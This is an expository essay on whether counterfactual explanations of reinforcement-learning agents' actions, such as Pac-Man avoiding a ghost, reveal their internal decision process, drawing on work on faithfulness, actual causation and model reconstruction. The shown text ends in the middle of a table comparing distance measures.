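# Do counterfactual explanations of an agent's action reveal how it decides?

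## What a counterfactual explanation of an action says

A counterfactual explanation of an agent's action is a slightly changed version of what the agent saw, in which it would have acted differently. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make trained agents understandable to people, have produced such explanations for Atari games, simulated taxis and a simulated bike-sharing system. People explain their own actions this way too. A driver who took a detour might say that she would have gone straight on if the road had been clear. It is harder to say what we learn from such an explanation when the agent is a neural network. The changed scene may reveal something about how the network arrives at its actions, or it may show only that the action is sensitive to the part of the scene that changed.

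### Agents, states and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error in an environment, such as a video game. At every step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its current situation as a grid of pixels or a list of numbers, and chooses an action, such as moving left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the immediate outcome. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the agent's goal as maximizing cumulative reward, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be good if it leads to more reward later.

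Training produces a policy, which is a function π that maps each state s to an action a, written π(s) = a, or to a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and a list of its weights doesn't explain to a person why the agent moved left.

The most common way to explain a single action is a saliency map, a heat map over the input image that marks the regions that most affect the output. One way to make one is to blur a patch of the image, run the policy again, and colour the patch according to how much the output changed. A bright spot on an enemy means that blurring the enemy changes the output a lot. The map doesn't show what the agent would do if the enemy were somewhere else or gone, which is what counterfactual explanations are meant to show.

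### From loan refusals to Space Invaders

The technique comes from a legal debate about automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) asked what a company could usefully tell someone whose loan application its algorithm had rejected. Their example answer is that the applicant earns £30,000 a year, and that the system would have offered the loan if the applicant earned £45,000. The technique borrows from philosophy the notion of the closest possible world, the one that differs least from the facts but has a different outcome. It also treats the algorithm a little like a person with beliefs, where q explains the person's belief in p if they would not believe p if q were false. Such an explanation need not match any causal relationship in the world. If a woman trusts a stranger more because he is a Capricorn, then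 "if he were not a Capricorn, she would trust him less" is a good explanation of her trust.

To find the closest world, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model f fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the output they want and d measures how far x′ lies from the original input x. They raise the weight λ step by step until the output comes close enough to y′.

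They also wrote that earlier work used "explanation" to mean an attempt to convey the internal logic of an algorithm, whereas counterfactuals "describe a dependency on the external facts that led to that decision." This was an advantage for their purposes, because the applicant can contest the decision, or try to earn more, without understanding the model, and the company need not disclose how the model works.

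Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to game-playing agents in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They call the state in which the agent acted the query state, and the altered version the counterfactual state. In their opening example, an agent playing Space Invaders moves left and shoots, but moves right when one enemy is deleted from the screen. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the area, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) credit this work as the first method of its kind.

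In symbols, given a query state s and an alternative action a′, the counterfactual state is

s′ = the state that minimises d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = a′.

If the counterfactual only has to produce a different action, the condition loosens to π(s′) ≠ π(s). *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives a small example with a taxi agent whose state has four parts: the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the total number of steps by which the taxi's coordinates differ, plus one if the passenger's location differs and one if the destination differs. In one state, the taxi is on the passenger's square and the trained agent chooses "pick up". Changing the destination doesn't change this action, but moving the taxi by one square or putting the passenger at another stop makes the agent drive instead. Both of these changes have distance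 1, so the action has more than one minimal counterfactual explanation.

When a state has four variables, a computer can search outwards from the query state until the action changes. A game screen has many thousands of pixels, so researchers instead train generative networks to draw the edited image. That image only approximates the smallest edit that would change the action, and may not change it at all.

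### The ghost in the maze

An example from *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) best shows how people read these images. An agent is playing Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects pills in a maze and dies if they touch a ghost. The agent does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. An onlooker cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the shortest route. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and Pac-Man goes right, along the fast path. Huber and colleagues conclude that this "indicates that the agent is afraid of the ghost."

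That sentence is easy to accept, and it runs together three claims of very different strength.

- **The flip claim:** in this state, deleting this ghost changes the policy's action to "right".
- **The dependence claim:** the agent's actions generally depend on where the ghosts are.
- **The process claim:** something inside the network represents danger, and that representation drives the detour.

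Running the policy on the edited image settles the flip claim, which concerns only two inputs and their outputs. If the agent had never learned the short route, deleting the ghost should not have sent it that way, so the image counts against one of the onlooker's two hypotheses. But the caption goes slightly further than the test, because a counterfactual state yields a single action and "would have taken the fastest path" predicts a series of actions in states that nobody has edited.

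The dependence claim needs evidence from other states. A policy might react to a ghost in that one corridor and ignore ghosts in the rest of the maze, and the edited image would look the same. Wachter and colleagues found a version of this problem in a network that predicts law students' grades. Their counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students. They concluded that if a counterfactual changes someone's race, the treatment of that individual depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because counterfactuals reveal only some of the dependencies. So a single edit can establish a dependence in one case, but it can't show that the dependence holds in other cases or rule out other dependencies.

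An agent's performance over many steps may be better evidence than edited images of what its decisions generally depend on. Huber and colleagues trained one Pac-Man agent with a small reward for every step in which no ghost killed it. It survived for about 6,490 steps on average, compared with roughly 700 for two agents rewarded for other things. An agent that ignored ghosts would be unlikely to survive that long, and the result covers many states rather than one.

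The process claim is different, because two networks that decide in different ways can have identical counterfactual states. Suppose one network estimates how likely Pac-Man is to die in each corridor and picks the safest. A second network makes no such estimate. Training has only strengthened a link between a ghost-shaped patch in the top right of the screen and the action "left", because going right in such states tended to end badly. Both networks take the detour, and both go right when the ghost disappears. "Afraid" is a fair, if colourful, description of the first network but a misleading one of the second.

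Huber and colleagues may well mean "afraid" loosely, as shorthand for "avoids ghosts". If so, they are making the dependence claim and don't need to explain how the network works internally. But a reader who looks at the image to learn why the agent turned away is likely to think they are making the process claim, and nothing in the image corrects that impression.

### What the explanations are for

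How much of this matters depends on how someone wants to use the explanation. The loan applicant needs only the flip claim, that this application would have succeeded with a higher income. A person who asks an agent "why not go right?" may also need only the flip claim, if all she wants is an example of a situation in which the agent would have gone right.

Olson and colleagues proposed a more demanding use, which they call acceptance testing. A user watches a replay of the agent, stops at key frames and asks for counterfactual states to judge whether the agent takes the relevant parts of the screen into account. Their test case was a Space Invaders agent that could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. If many edits change other objects but leave the cannon as it was, the user may suspect that the agent cannot see it. This is a claim about what the action does not depend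 on, and it needs many edits to support it, because by Wachter and colleagues' rule a single image with the cannon unchanged would be no evidence for it.

Huber and colleagues argue that spotting a broken agent is a simple task, and that explanations should also help people understand what strategy a working agent pursues and which of several agents suits a given job. For that, the user has to see *how* an object must change as well as which object. A strategy is a pattern across many states, so a claim about strategy is also a claim about what the agent's actions depend on. A description such as "this agent stays away from ghosts and ignores cherries" can be true and useful even if nobody knows how the network computes its actions.

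Papers in the field, however, often suggest that counterfactual explanations show how an agent decides. Olson and colleagues open with the need to make sure that agents "are making decisions for the right reasons", and Elashkin and Grumberg use nearly the same words. More recently, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, applied four counterfactual methods to an agent that moves bikes between five docking stations, and presented them as able to "reveal the reasoning behind RL agent behavior." The methods produce alternative station records (bike counts, weather, shortages and so on) for which the agent would have made a different transfer. The evaluation measures how often and how fast the methods find an alternative, how close and how varied the alternatives are, and whether they stay within the stations' limits. It does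 not address whether the alternatives reveal the agent's reasoning, which depends on what one means by reasoning.

### What an edited state leaves fixed

Gajcin and Dusparic raise a separate difficulty in their overview. They argue that the usual definition suits agents badly because it comes from systems, such as loan scorers, that make one prediction from one input. An agent's action may also depend on its current goal, how it weighs competing objectives, unexpected outside events, social expectations, and what happened earlier. They illustrate this with a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and where crossing icy squares occasionally brings a large penalty. If the agent moves right, it may be because it picked up the blue key earlier, because it is heading for the distant blue lock, or because it prefers the fast route across the ice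 to the safe one. A counterfactual that changes only the layout of the squares would not reveal any of these reasons.

In their taxi example, a passenger wonders why the car is taking the long way round. The taxi is on its way to collect someone else, and it would have taken the shorter route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger. A counterfactual that changed the streets instead of the goal would not answer the passenger's question.

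How serious the objection is depends on where the missing factor is represented. A policy without memory computes its action from the current state alone, so an earlier event can affect the action only through its effect on that state. If the blue key appears in the agent's inventory, an edit can swap it for a red one. An edit can also change a goal that the designers feed to the network as part of its input. But training usually builds a preference for speed over safety into the weights, through the reward, and no edit to the state can change it. Finding out what the agent would have done with other priorities requires another policy. If the network does have a memory, changing the image on the screen does not change the memory's contents.

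The ghost example has this gap too. An agent rewarded for points may turn away from the ghost because dying would end its scoring, while an agent rewarded only for survival may turn away from the same ghost to stay alive. Deleting the ghost can make both agents take the short path. The edit shows that the action depends on the ghost, but not why training made the ghost matter.

Counterfactual explanations are also harder to give when actions unfold over time. Gajcin and Dusparic show a chess position together with a counterfactual position in which a different move would be best. The two boards look much alike, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. They conclude that distance between states should reflect how many steps of play separate them. They also conclude that explanations for many users should cover a whole plan or route, since a single action, such as one turn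 of a steering wheel, means little by itself.

### Faithful to what?

Two terms from research on language-processing systems help to say how an explanation can go wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model." (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic use "plausibility" for something else, namely whether an edited state is realistic, so that no station holds more bikes than it has room for.)

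An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text, but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation signals a wrong answer, but none of the highlights reflect how the system reached its answer. Plausibility without faithfulness may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

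"Afraid of the ghost" is an extremely plausible explanation, but it is harder to say whether it is faithful. This is partly because faithfulness is defined in terms of a model's reasoning process, a term that Jacovi and Goldberg themselves find obscure. They ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two such processes can be compared. They found no standard answer, only working assumptions that different researchers had adopted, and they called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of judging explanations simply faithful or unfaithful.

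Later writers have understood faithfulness in two ways. Some judge an explanation by how well it matches the model's internal process. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ties faithfulness to the model's "underlying reasoning process" and warns that a fluent explanation can miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output. *RFEval* (2026), a test for language models that reason in text, likewise requires an explanation to reflect the internal reasoning process. In the philosophy of science, *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reports how the model is organised, and points out that many mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour. This report uses *process faithfulness* to mean how accurately an explanation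 represents the internal computation that leads from input to action.

Others define faithfulness by what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it makes an observer better at predicting the model's answers in similar cases. For example, if a language model gives different diagnoses to two patients who differ only in age, a faithful explanation should mention age. In this report, *behavioural faithfulness* means how accurately an explanation represents what the policy does across inputs, regardless of what happens inside it.

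Neither usage is wrong, but it is easy to confuse them. Elashkin and Grumberg state that their taxi explanations have "100% fidelity to the agent's actual logic", and in the same sentence that their algorithm treats the policy as a black box, with no access to its weights. The explanations are faithful to the policy's behaviour, since every state they report comes with the action the policy takes there, but "logic" suggests more than behaviour.

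Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that checks explanations of reinforcement learning agents by running the agent. They call a counterfactual "faithful by construction" if the agent's action changes in the edited state. One of their sample explanations, from a survival game, is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. To test this, the system can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the action stays the same, the explanation fails. If the action changes, Kim and colleagues count the explanation as corroborated, but the test confirms only that the action depended on iron in that state. It doesn't establish that the agent was prioritising anything, since a network that had merely linked iron on the screen to making pickaxes would also pass.

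The same applies to the Pac-Man image. If the policy does go right once the ghost is gone, the image is behaviourally faithful about those two states. Reading it as a rule about ghosts is a prediction about the agent's behaviour in untested states, which more runs of the policy could confirm or refute. Reading it as fear is a claim to process faithfulness, and that claim would not hold for both imaginary networks, even though their edited images are identical.

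## What input-output behaviour can settle about a decision process

The two imaginary Pac-Man networks have identical edited images, although one estimates danger and the other only links a ghost-shaped patch to the action "left". This isn't a quirk of the example. It follows from the definition of a counterfactual state, and it would hold for a million images as well as for one:

1. Of all the states s′ in which the policy picks the alternative action a′, the counterfactual state is the one closest to the query state. This definition mentions the policy's actions and the distance measure, and nothing else about the policy.
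2. If two policies choose the same action in every state, then the same states satisfy π(s′) = a′ for both. Minimising the same distance over the same states gives the same result, so the two policies share all their counterfactual states.
3. Two networks can compute the same function through different internal steps.
4. Therefore no set of counterfactual states, however large, can reveal which of two such networks it came from.

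The first step also applies outside games. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) defines the counterfactuals of a yes-or-no classifier in the same way, from the classifier's decisions and a cost function. The distance measure strongly affects which state counts as closest, but researchers choose it, so it carries no information about the network. A search program that uses the network's internal activations might return different images for two equivalent networks, but whether an image is a counterfactual state still depends only on the action and the distance.

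For the third step, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a pair of tiny networks that anyone can check by hand. Both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and both use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. The first network outputs ReLU(h) and the second outputs ReLU(k), where

h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)

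k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂).

When x₁ is 1 or more, h and k are equal. When x₁ is below 1 they differ, but neither is positive, so the final ReLU turns both into zero. With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0, for example, the first network computes −0.5 on the way to its output and the second computes 0, and both output 0. This difference is too small to count as two styles of reasoning, but it is enough to establish the third step, and the argument places no limit on how large the internal difference can be.

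### Two ways to keep away from a ghost

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a ghost D cells ahead. It retreats if D is 2 or less and advances otherwise. Here are two mechanisms that would produce this behaviour.

Mechanism 1 compares D with the number 2. Mechanism 2 predicts that the distance between the agent and the ghost will be D − 2 if each moves one cell towards the other, and the agent retreats if that distance is 0 or less.

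| Distance D | Mechanism 1: is D at most 2? | Mechanism 2: predicted distance | Action under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −1 | retreat |
| 2 | yes | 0 | retreat |
| 3 | no | 1 | advance |
| 4 | no | 2 | advance |

Both mechanisms have the same counterfactual states. For example, if the ghost is 2 cells away, the closest state with a different action has it 3 cells away, and if the ghost is 5 cells away, the closest such state has it 2 cells away. The explanation "It retreated, but it would have advanced if the ghost had been one cell further off" is therefore true of both mechanisms, but "It retreated because it foresaw a collision" is true only of mechanism 2.

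Now suppose some ghosts move two cells per step and the state includes the ghost's speed. Mechanism 2 predicts a distance of D − 3 for a fast ghost, so it retreats at D = 3. Mechanism 1 does not use speed, so it advances. With the ghost still three cells away, editing its speed from one to two therefore distinguishes the mechanisms, which no edit to its position could do.

This is consistent with the argument, because the two mechanisms compute the same function only in states where all ghosts are slow. In practice, nobody checks a policy in every state, so "the same behaviour" nearly always means the same behaviour in the states that someone tried. Trying more varied states can rule out mechanisms that fitted the earlier results.

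But it can't rule out all of them. Let v be the ghost's speed. Mechanism 2 predicts that the distance at the next step will be D − 1 − v, while mechanism 3 makes no prediction and compares D with v + 1. These are the same inequality rearranged, so the two mechanisms agree at every distance and speed. But only mechanism 2 computes the distance at the next step, which other parts of the network could use, say to decide how far to run. If no other part uses it, the difference may hardly matter.

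The test with the fast ghost is also more informative when the agent retreats than when it advances. A retreat at D = 3 rules out mechanism 1, but an advance doesn't rule out prediction. An agent that met only slow ghosts in training might have the 2 in "D − 2" fixed in its weights, in which case it would predict D − 2 for ghosts of any speed.

### Two causes, and a cause with a backup

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces counterfactual explanations to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, and holds that such explanations get their explanatory force mainly from their link to causation. In Lewis's 1973 theory, as Baltimore (2011) describes it, an event e causally depends on an event c if e would not have occurred without c, and c causes e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e.

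An effect doesn't always depend on its cause. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* takes an example from the legal literature in which two fires are advancing on a house. Fire A gets there first and burns it down. Fire A is the cause, and many juries would agree, but without it fire B would have destroyed the house anyway. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* that counterfactual explanations in machine learning rely on the "but for" test, which counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. They therefore miss two kinds of case. In *overdetermination*, several causes are at work and each would have been enough. In *preemption*, one cause acts and prevents another from acting. The two cases have quite different consequences for edited game states.

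Overdetermination is the less serious of the two problems. Suppose there are two ghosts in the right-hand corridor, and either would be enough to send the agent left. Deleting just one changes nothing, but deleting both sends the agent right. Someone who edits one object at a time will wrongly conclude that these ghosts don't affect the agent's choice.

Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. Removing one match saves the forest in the version where it takes both to burn it down, but not in the version where either is enough. Ghosts can affect an action in the same two ways, so running the policy with both ghosts, with each one alone and with neither shows exactly how the action depends on them. Overdetermination can therefore mislead people about the dependence claim, but testing more edits corrects the mistake. The number of combinations doubles with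 every object, so ten objects need 1,024 runs.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, discusses the same problem for experiments that disable parts of a network one at a time. He suggests intervening on combinations of parts and switching on parts that were off. The second suggestion also works for game states. Adding one ghost to an empty corridor sends the agent left, which shows that one ghost is enough.

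Preemption is worse, because more edits don't help. Suppose a network has two ghost detectors, one for shape and one for colour, and the agent retreats if either fires. In one version, the colour detector is a backup, and the shape detector turns it off whenever the shape detector fires. In the other, the detectors are independent.

| Shape visible | Colour visible | Firing, with backup | Firing, if independent | Action under both |
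|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | shape | shape and colour | retreat |
| yes | no | shape | shape | retreat |
| no | yes | colour | colour | retreat |
| no | no | none | none | advance |

The two networks take the same action in all four rows, so editing the screen cannot distinguish them. But when an ordinary ghost appears, as in the first row, the shape detector alone produces the retreat in one network, while both detectors contribute to it in the other.

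Halpern and Pearl analyse a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke can't distinguish this from a case in which both rocks hit at once, because in both cases the bottle breaks if either of them throws. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. They conclude that showing which of two candidates was the cause requires a variable that would differ between the two possibilities. For the policy, the screen and the action correspond to the throws and the broken bottle, and the variable that differs is whether the colour detector fired, which is inside the network.

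A later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which Woydt and colleagues use, turns this into a test. An event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome no longer happens.
- No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

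*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies the test to the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it, so we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause of its breaking. In the network with a backup, we keep the colour detector silent and switch off the shape detector. The agent advances, so the shape detector's firing caused the retreat. In the other network, the colour detector was firing. If we keep it firing and switch off the shape detector, the agent still retreats, so only the two firings together count as a cause. The test therefore distinguishes the two networks, but it requires setting a detector directly. Removing the ghost's colour from the screen would silence the colour detector, but removing its shape as well makes both networks advance, so this change to the input does not distinguish them.

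Applying the definition to a whole network would be hard. Woydt and colleagues give a procedure that finds every actual cause of an outcome, but it needs a complete causal model, and they report that it is practical for models of up to 15 variables. The problem is real, since Mueller notes that researchers have found components in language models that take over when others are disabled. He adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, where the contributions of several components usually add up.

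Mueller also describes a case in which each step depends on the one before, but the last doesn't depend on the first. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and lives. She ducked because of the boulder, and she lived because she ducked, but she would also have lived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a ghost might change several of a policy network's internal quantities in ways whose effects on the action cancel out. Deleting the ghost would then leave the action unchanged, even though the network had processed the ghost. So an edit that doesn't change the action is weak evidence that the network ignored the object.

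Lewis later revised his theory fairly radically in response to doubts about preemption, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Users of counterfactual explanations can keep the simple version if they treat it as a claim about what the action depends on.

### Possibilities and reasons

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Explanation Hacking* that counterfactual methods provide modal information, which is about what would happen in other possible cases. This helps people see where the boundary between two decisions lies, but in their view the methods "do not provide the direct reason why AI systems make decisions".

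Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of a bank's system that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. He would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger. He would also have got it if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Both counterfactuals are true. Suppose age weighed most heavily in the decision. He could act on the second counterfactual, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. One decision can have thousands of counterfactuals, so a company that would rather not mention age can pick another. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers make choices about their data until a result looks statistically significant.

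This criticism is sound, but it concerns the dependence claim more than the process claim. How much age matters to the bank's decisions is largely a fact about the system's inputs and outputs, so more counterfactuals could reveal it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest, as one remedy, combining the counterfactuals of many applicants and looking for the features that matter throughout. The same could be done with a game-playing agent. If deleting the ghost and moving a pill would each have sent Pac-Man right, neither image shows which usually matters more, but counterfactuals from a few hundred states might.

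### Explaining an action by what it depends on

A defender of counterfactual explanations can accept all of this and still deny that anything is missing. According to Woodward (1997), to explain an outcome is to show how it would change if the conditions behind it changed, and a good explanation does this for a range of possible changes. A formula that correctly predicts how much taller a plant would have grown with more water or fertiliser explains the plant's height, even though it leaves out everything that happens inside the plant. Woodward's later book *Making Things Happen* makes the possibility of intervention essential to both causation and explanation, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Philosophers call such accounts interventionist.

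Edited states do very well by this standard, because the experimenter changes one part of the input, keeps every weight the same, and runs the policy again. Few experiments on plants or people are this well controlled. If the agent goes right when the ghost is removed, then "because of the ghost" is a good answer to "why did it go left rather than right?" How the network works internally is a different question.

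I think this reply succeeds for the flip claim, which then explains one action rather than just describing a difference between two images. The reply also supports the dependence claim when there are many edits, because a single edit answers only one question about how things might have been different, and Woodward asks for a range of them.

Woodward's test asks how things might have been different, and it applies to the parts inside a network as well as to its inputs. We can ask what the agent would have done if the shape detector had been switched off and the colour detector held fixed. The answer differs between the network with a backup and the network without one, and editing the screen doesn't reveal it, so such edits can't establish the process claim. An interventionist should therefore regard process claims as ordinary causal claims that need interventions inside the network.

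### If behaviour is all there is to reasoning

A bolder reply is to reject the third step of the argument. Perhaps two networks that always act alike also reason alike, and differ only in how they implement that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on this idea, which they called the *model assumption*: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, and that an explanation is unfaithful if following it would lead to different decisions from the model's own.

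If the model assumption is true, behaviour can in principle establish the process claim, because a policy's behaviour then determines its reasoning. But Jacovi and Goldberg present the assumption as something other researchers take for granted, and leave its merits for later discussion. We can easily accept that two models running the same process on the same input should give the same output. The assumption also requires that models with the same outputs run the same process, and the networks with and without a backup detector are a counterexample to this, unless "reasoning process" just means behaviour. Under that definition, "the agent foresaw a collision" adds nothing to "the agent keeps its distance", and the process claim becomes the dependence claim.

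Jacovi and Goldberg list two more assumptions, and the examples above cast doubt on both. The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A counterfactual state is by design a similar input with a different decision, so the assumption implies that the agent reasoned differently there. That is doubtful, because Mechanism 1 runs the same comparison at D = 2 and at D = 3 and only the result differs.

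The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg note, without necessarily endorsing it, that this assumption underlies the use of heat maps as explanations and tests that erase the "most relevant" part of an input to see whether the decision changes. The assumption fails if either of two ghosts alone is enough to send the agent left, because the effect of erasing one depends on whether the other is there.

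A more modest position is that the internal differences are real but explanations should ignore them. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it for attribution methods, which give every input feature a share of the credit for an output. Their axiom of *implementation invariance* requires a method to give identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. An earlier paper, *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), also held that a network's attributions should depend only on its functionality.

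Their reason is that a network often has more adjustable weights than it needs, so several settings of the weights can give the same function, and which setting training arrives at may depend only on the random numbers it started from. It would be odd if the explanation of a decision changed because of that. The axiom excludes some well-known methods, including DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer, and each gives different attributions for the two small ReLU networks described earlier, although the networks' outputs never differ. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant aspects of a model's structure instead of its decision surface.

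Counterfactual states automatically satisfy the same requirement, by the second step of the argument. This apparent defect is a merit for some purposes. Someone who wants to know what an agent will do around ghosts has no use for differences that never affect its actions, and the axiom keeps those differences out of the dependence claim.

Whether the detail is irrelevant depends on what the developer wants to do next. If she goes on training the agent, or removes some of its units to save memory, two networks that used to act alike may start to act differently. Removing the shape detector and its connections would leave both two-detector networks with a working colour detector. But if she damaged only the link from the shape detector to the action, the agent whose network has a backup would walk into ordinary ghosts, because the shape detector would still suppress the colour detector. The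 agent with the other network would still retreat. Sundararajan and colleagues write in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

### Rebuilding the policy from its counterfactuals

The last reply is that enough counterfactuals should settle the entire function from states to actions. Each one rules out every process that would have led to a different action in either the actual state or the counterfactual one. If the counterfactual state really is the closest one, it rules out far more. Suppose the agent advances when the ghost is 5 cells away, and the closest state in which it retreats has the ghost 2 cells away. Then it must also advance at 3, 4, 6 and 7 cells, because otherwise one of those states would have been closer. One exact counterfactual thus settles the action in a neighbourhood of states.

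Dissanayake and Dutta show that counterfactuals can be used to reconstruct classifiers that answer yes or no. Their method uses the fact that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary between "yes" and "no" at a right angle, if the boundary is smooth and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Each counterfactual therefore reveals a point on the boundary and the boundary's direction at that point. If the boundary is flat, a single counterfactual is enough to reconstruct the model completely, provided that the system gives counterfactuals for both "yes" and "no" decisions.

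Curved boundaries need more. For networks built from ReLU operations, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the space of inputs into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell. If they ask for the counterfactuals of n random inputs, the probability of a successful reconstruction is at least

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ,

where k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Every such cell is the place where the counterfactuals of some region of inputs end up, and v is the volume of the smallest of these regions, as a share of the whole space. If the boundary crosses 50 cells and v is 1%, about 690 queries push this bound to 95%. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and makes the smallest region smaller, so it takes more queries.

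They also tested it on four real datasets about incomes, criminal reoffending and credit. The target was a small neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units. They asked for counterfactuals only for rejected cases, and trained a second network, the surrogate, on the answers. After 400 queries, a surrogate with the same architecture as the target matched the target's decision on 91% to 99% of inputs, depending on the dataset and on how they chose the test inputs.

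This is the best support counterfactuals can give the dependence claim. Someone who has a near-perfect copy of the function can work out how the decision depends on any feature or combination of features, including in the overdetermined cases that single edits miss. But Dissanayake and Dutta measured success by how often the two models agree, and the copy may work differently inside. When they repeated the experiment with a surrogate that had a third hidden layer, which the target lacked, it agreed with the target on 90% to 97% of inputs. So a network with a different structure could learn the target's behaviour from the counterfactuals almost equally well, as the same-function argument would lead one to expect.

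It is also unclear how well the method would work for agents that see a screen. An agent usually has more than two actions, and Dissanayake and Dutta leave models with more than two outputs to future work. The number of input features also matters. For boundaries enclosing a convex region (one without dents), they prove that the expected error shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of queries and d is the number of features. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many queries with 3 features, but about a thousand times as many with 21. The error fell faster in their simulations. Still, a game screen has thousands of pixels, and a handful of edited images is far too few to reconstruct a policy.

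Even so, behaviour can be evidence about the process if we add assumptions about what the network could plausibly have learned. Suppose an agent trained with ghosts of speeds one, two and three also keeps exactly the right distance from ghosts of speeds four to ten. A network that had memorised a separate threshold for each of the three speeds would probably fail on the new ones, so the agent is more likely to calculate something from the ghost's speed. We still can't tell whether it calculates the distance at the next step or the threshold v + 1, because both lead to the same action at every speed.

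## Minimal edits, adversarial examples and the choice of distance

A counterfactual state is the closest state in which the policy acts differently, and people who attack neural networks search for almost the same thing. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small to see, that makes a network give a wrong output. In one case, an image classifier labelled a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle. Researchers have studied such inputs as a weakness since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations. If one search produces both, why does one result count as an explanation and the other as a malfunction?

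### One search problem

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for a counterfactual and the search for an adversarial example as a single problem, which is to find the input closest to the original that the network assigns to some other class. Replacing the network with a policy and the classes with actions gives the definition of a counterfactual state. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, and Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw the overlap as an advantage, because attackers had already developed fast search methods for very large networks. Attacks have also targeted the policies of reinforcement learning agents, in work from 2017 that Freiesleben cites.

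### Three reasons for one decision

The distance measure has a large effect on the result. Suppose an agent is hiding from two ghosts, which are x₁ and x₂ cells away, and comes out when 4x₁ + 3x₂ is at least 12. Both ghosts are now one cell away, so the sum is 7 and the agent stays hidden. The smallest change that would bring it out depends on how we measure the size of a change.

| Distance measure | Smallest edit | Explanation |
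|---|---|---|
| Straight-line (Euclidean) | +0.8 to x₁ and +0.6 to x₂ | It would have come out if both ghosts had been a little further off. |
| Sum of absolute changes | +1.25 to x₁ | It would have come out if the first ghost had been further off. |
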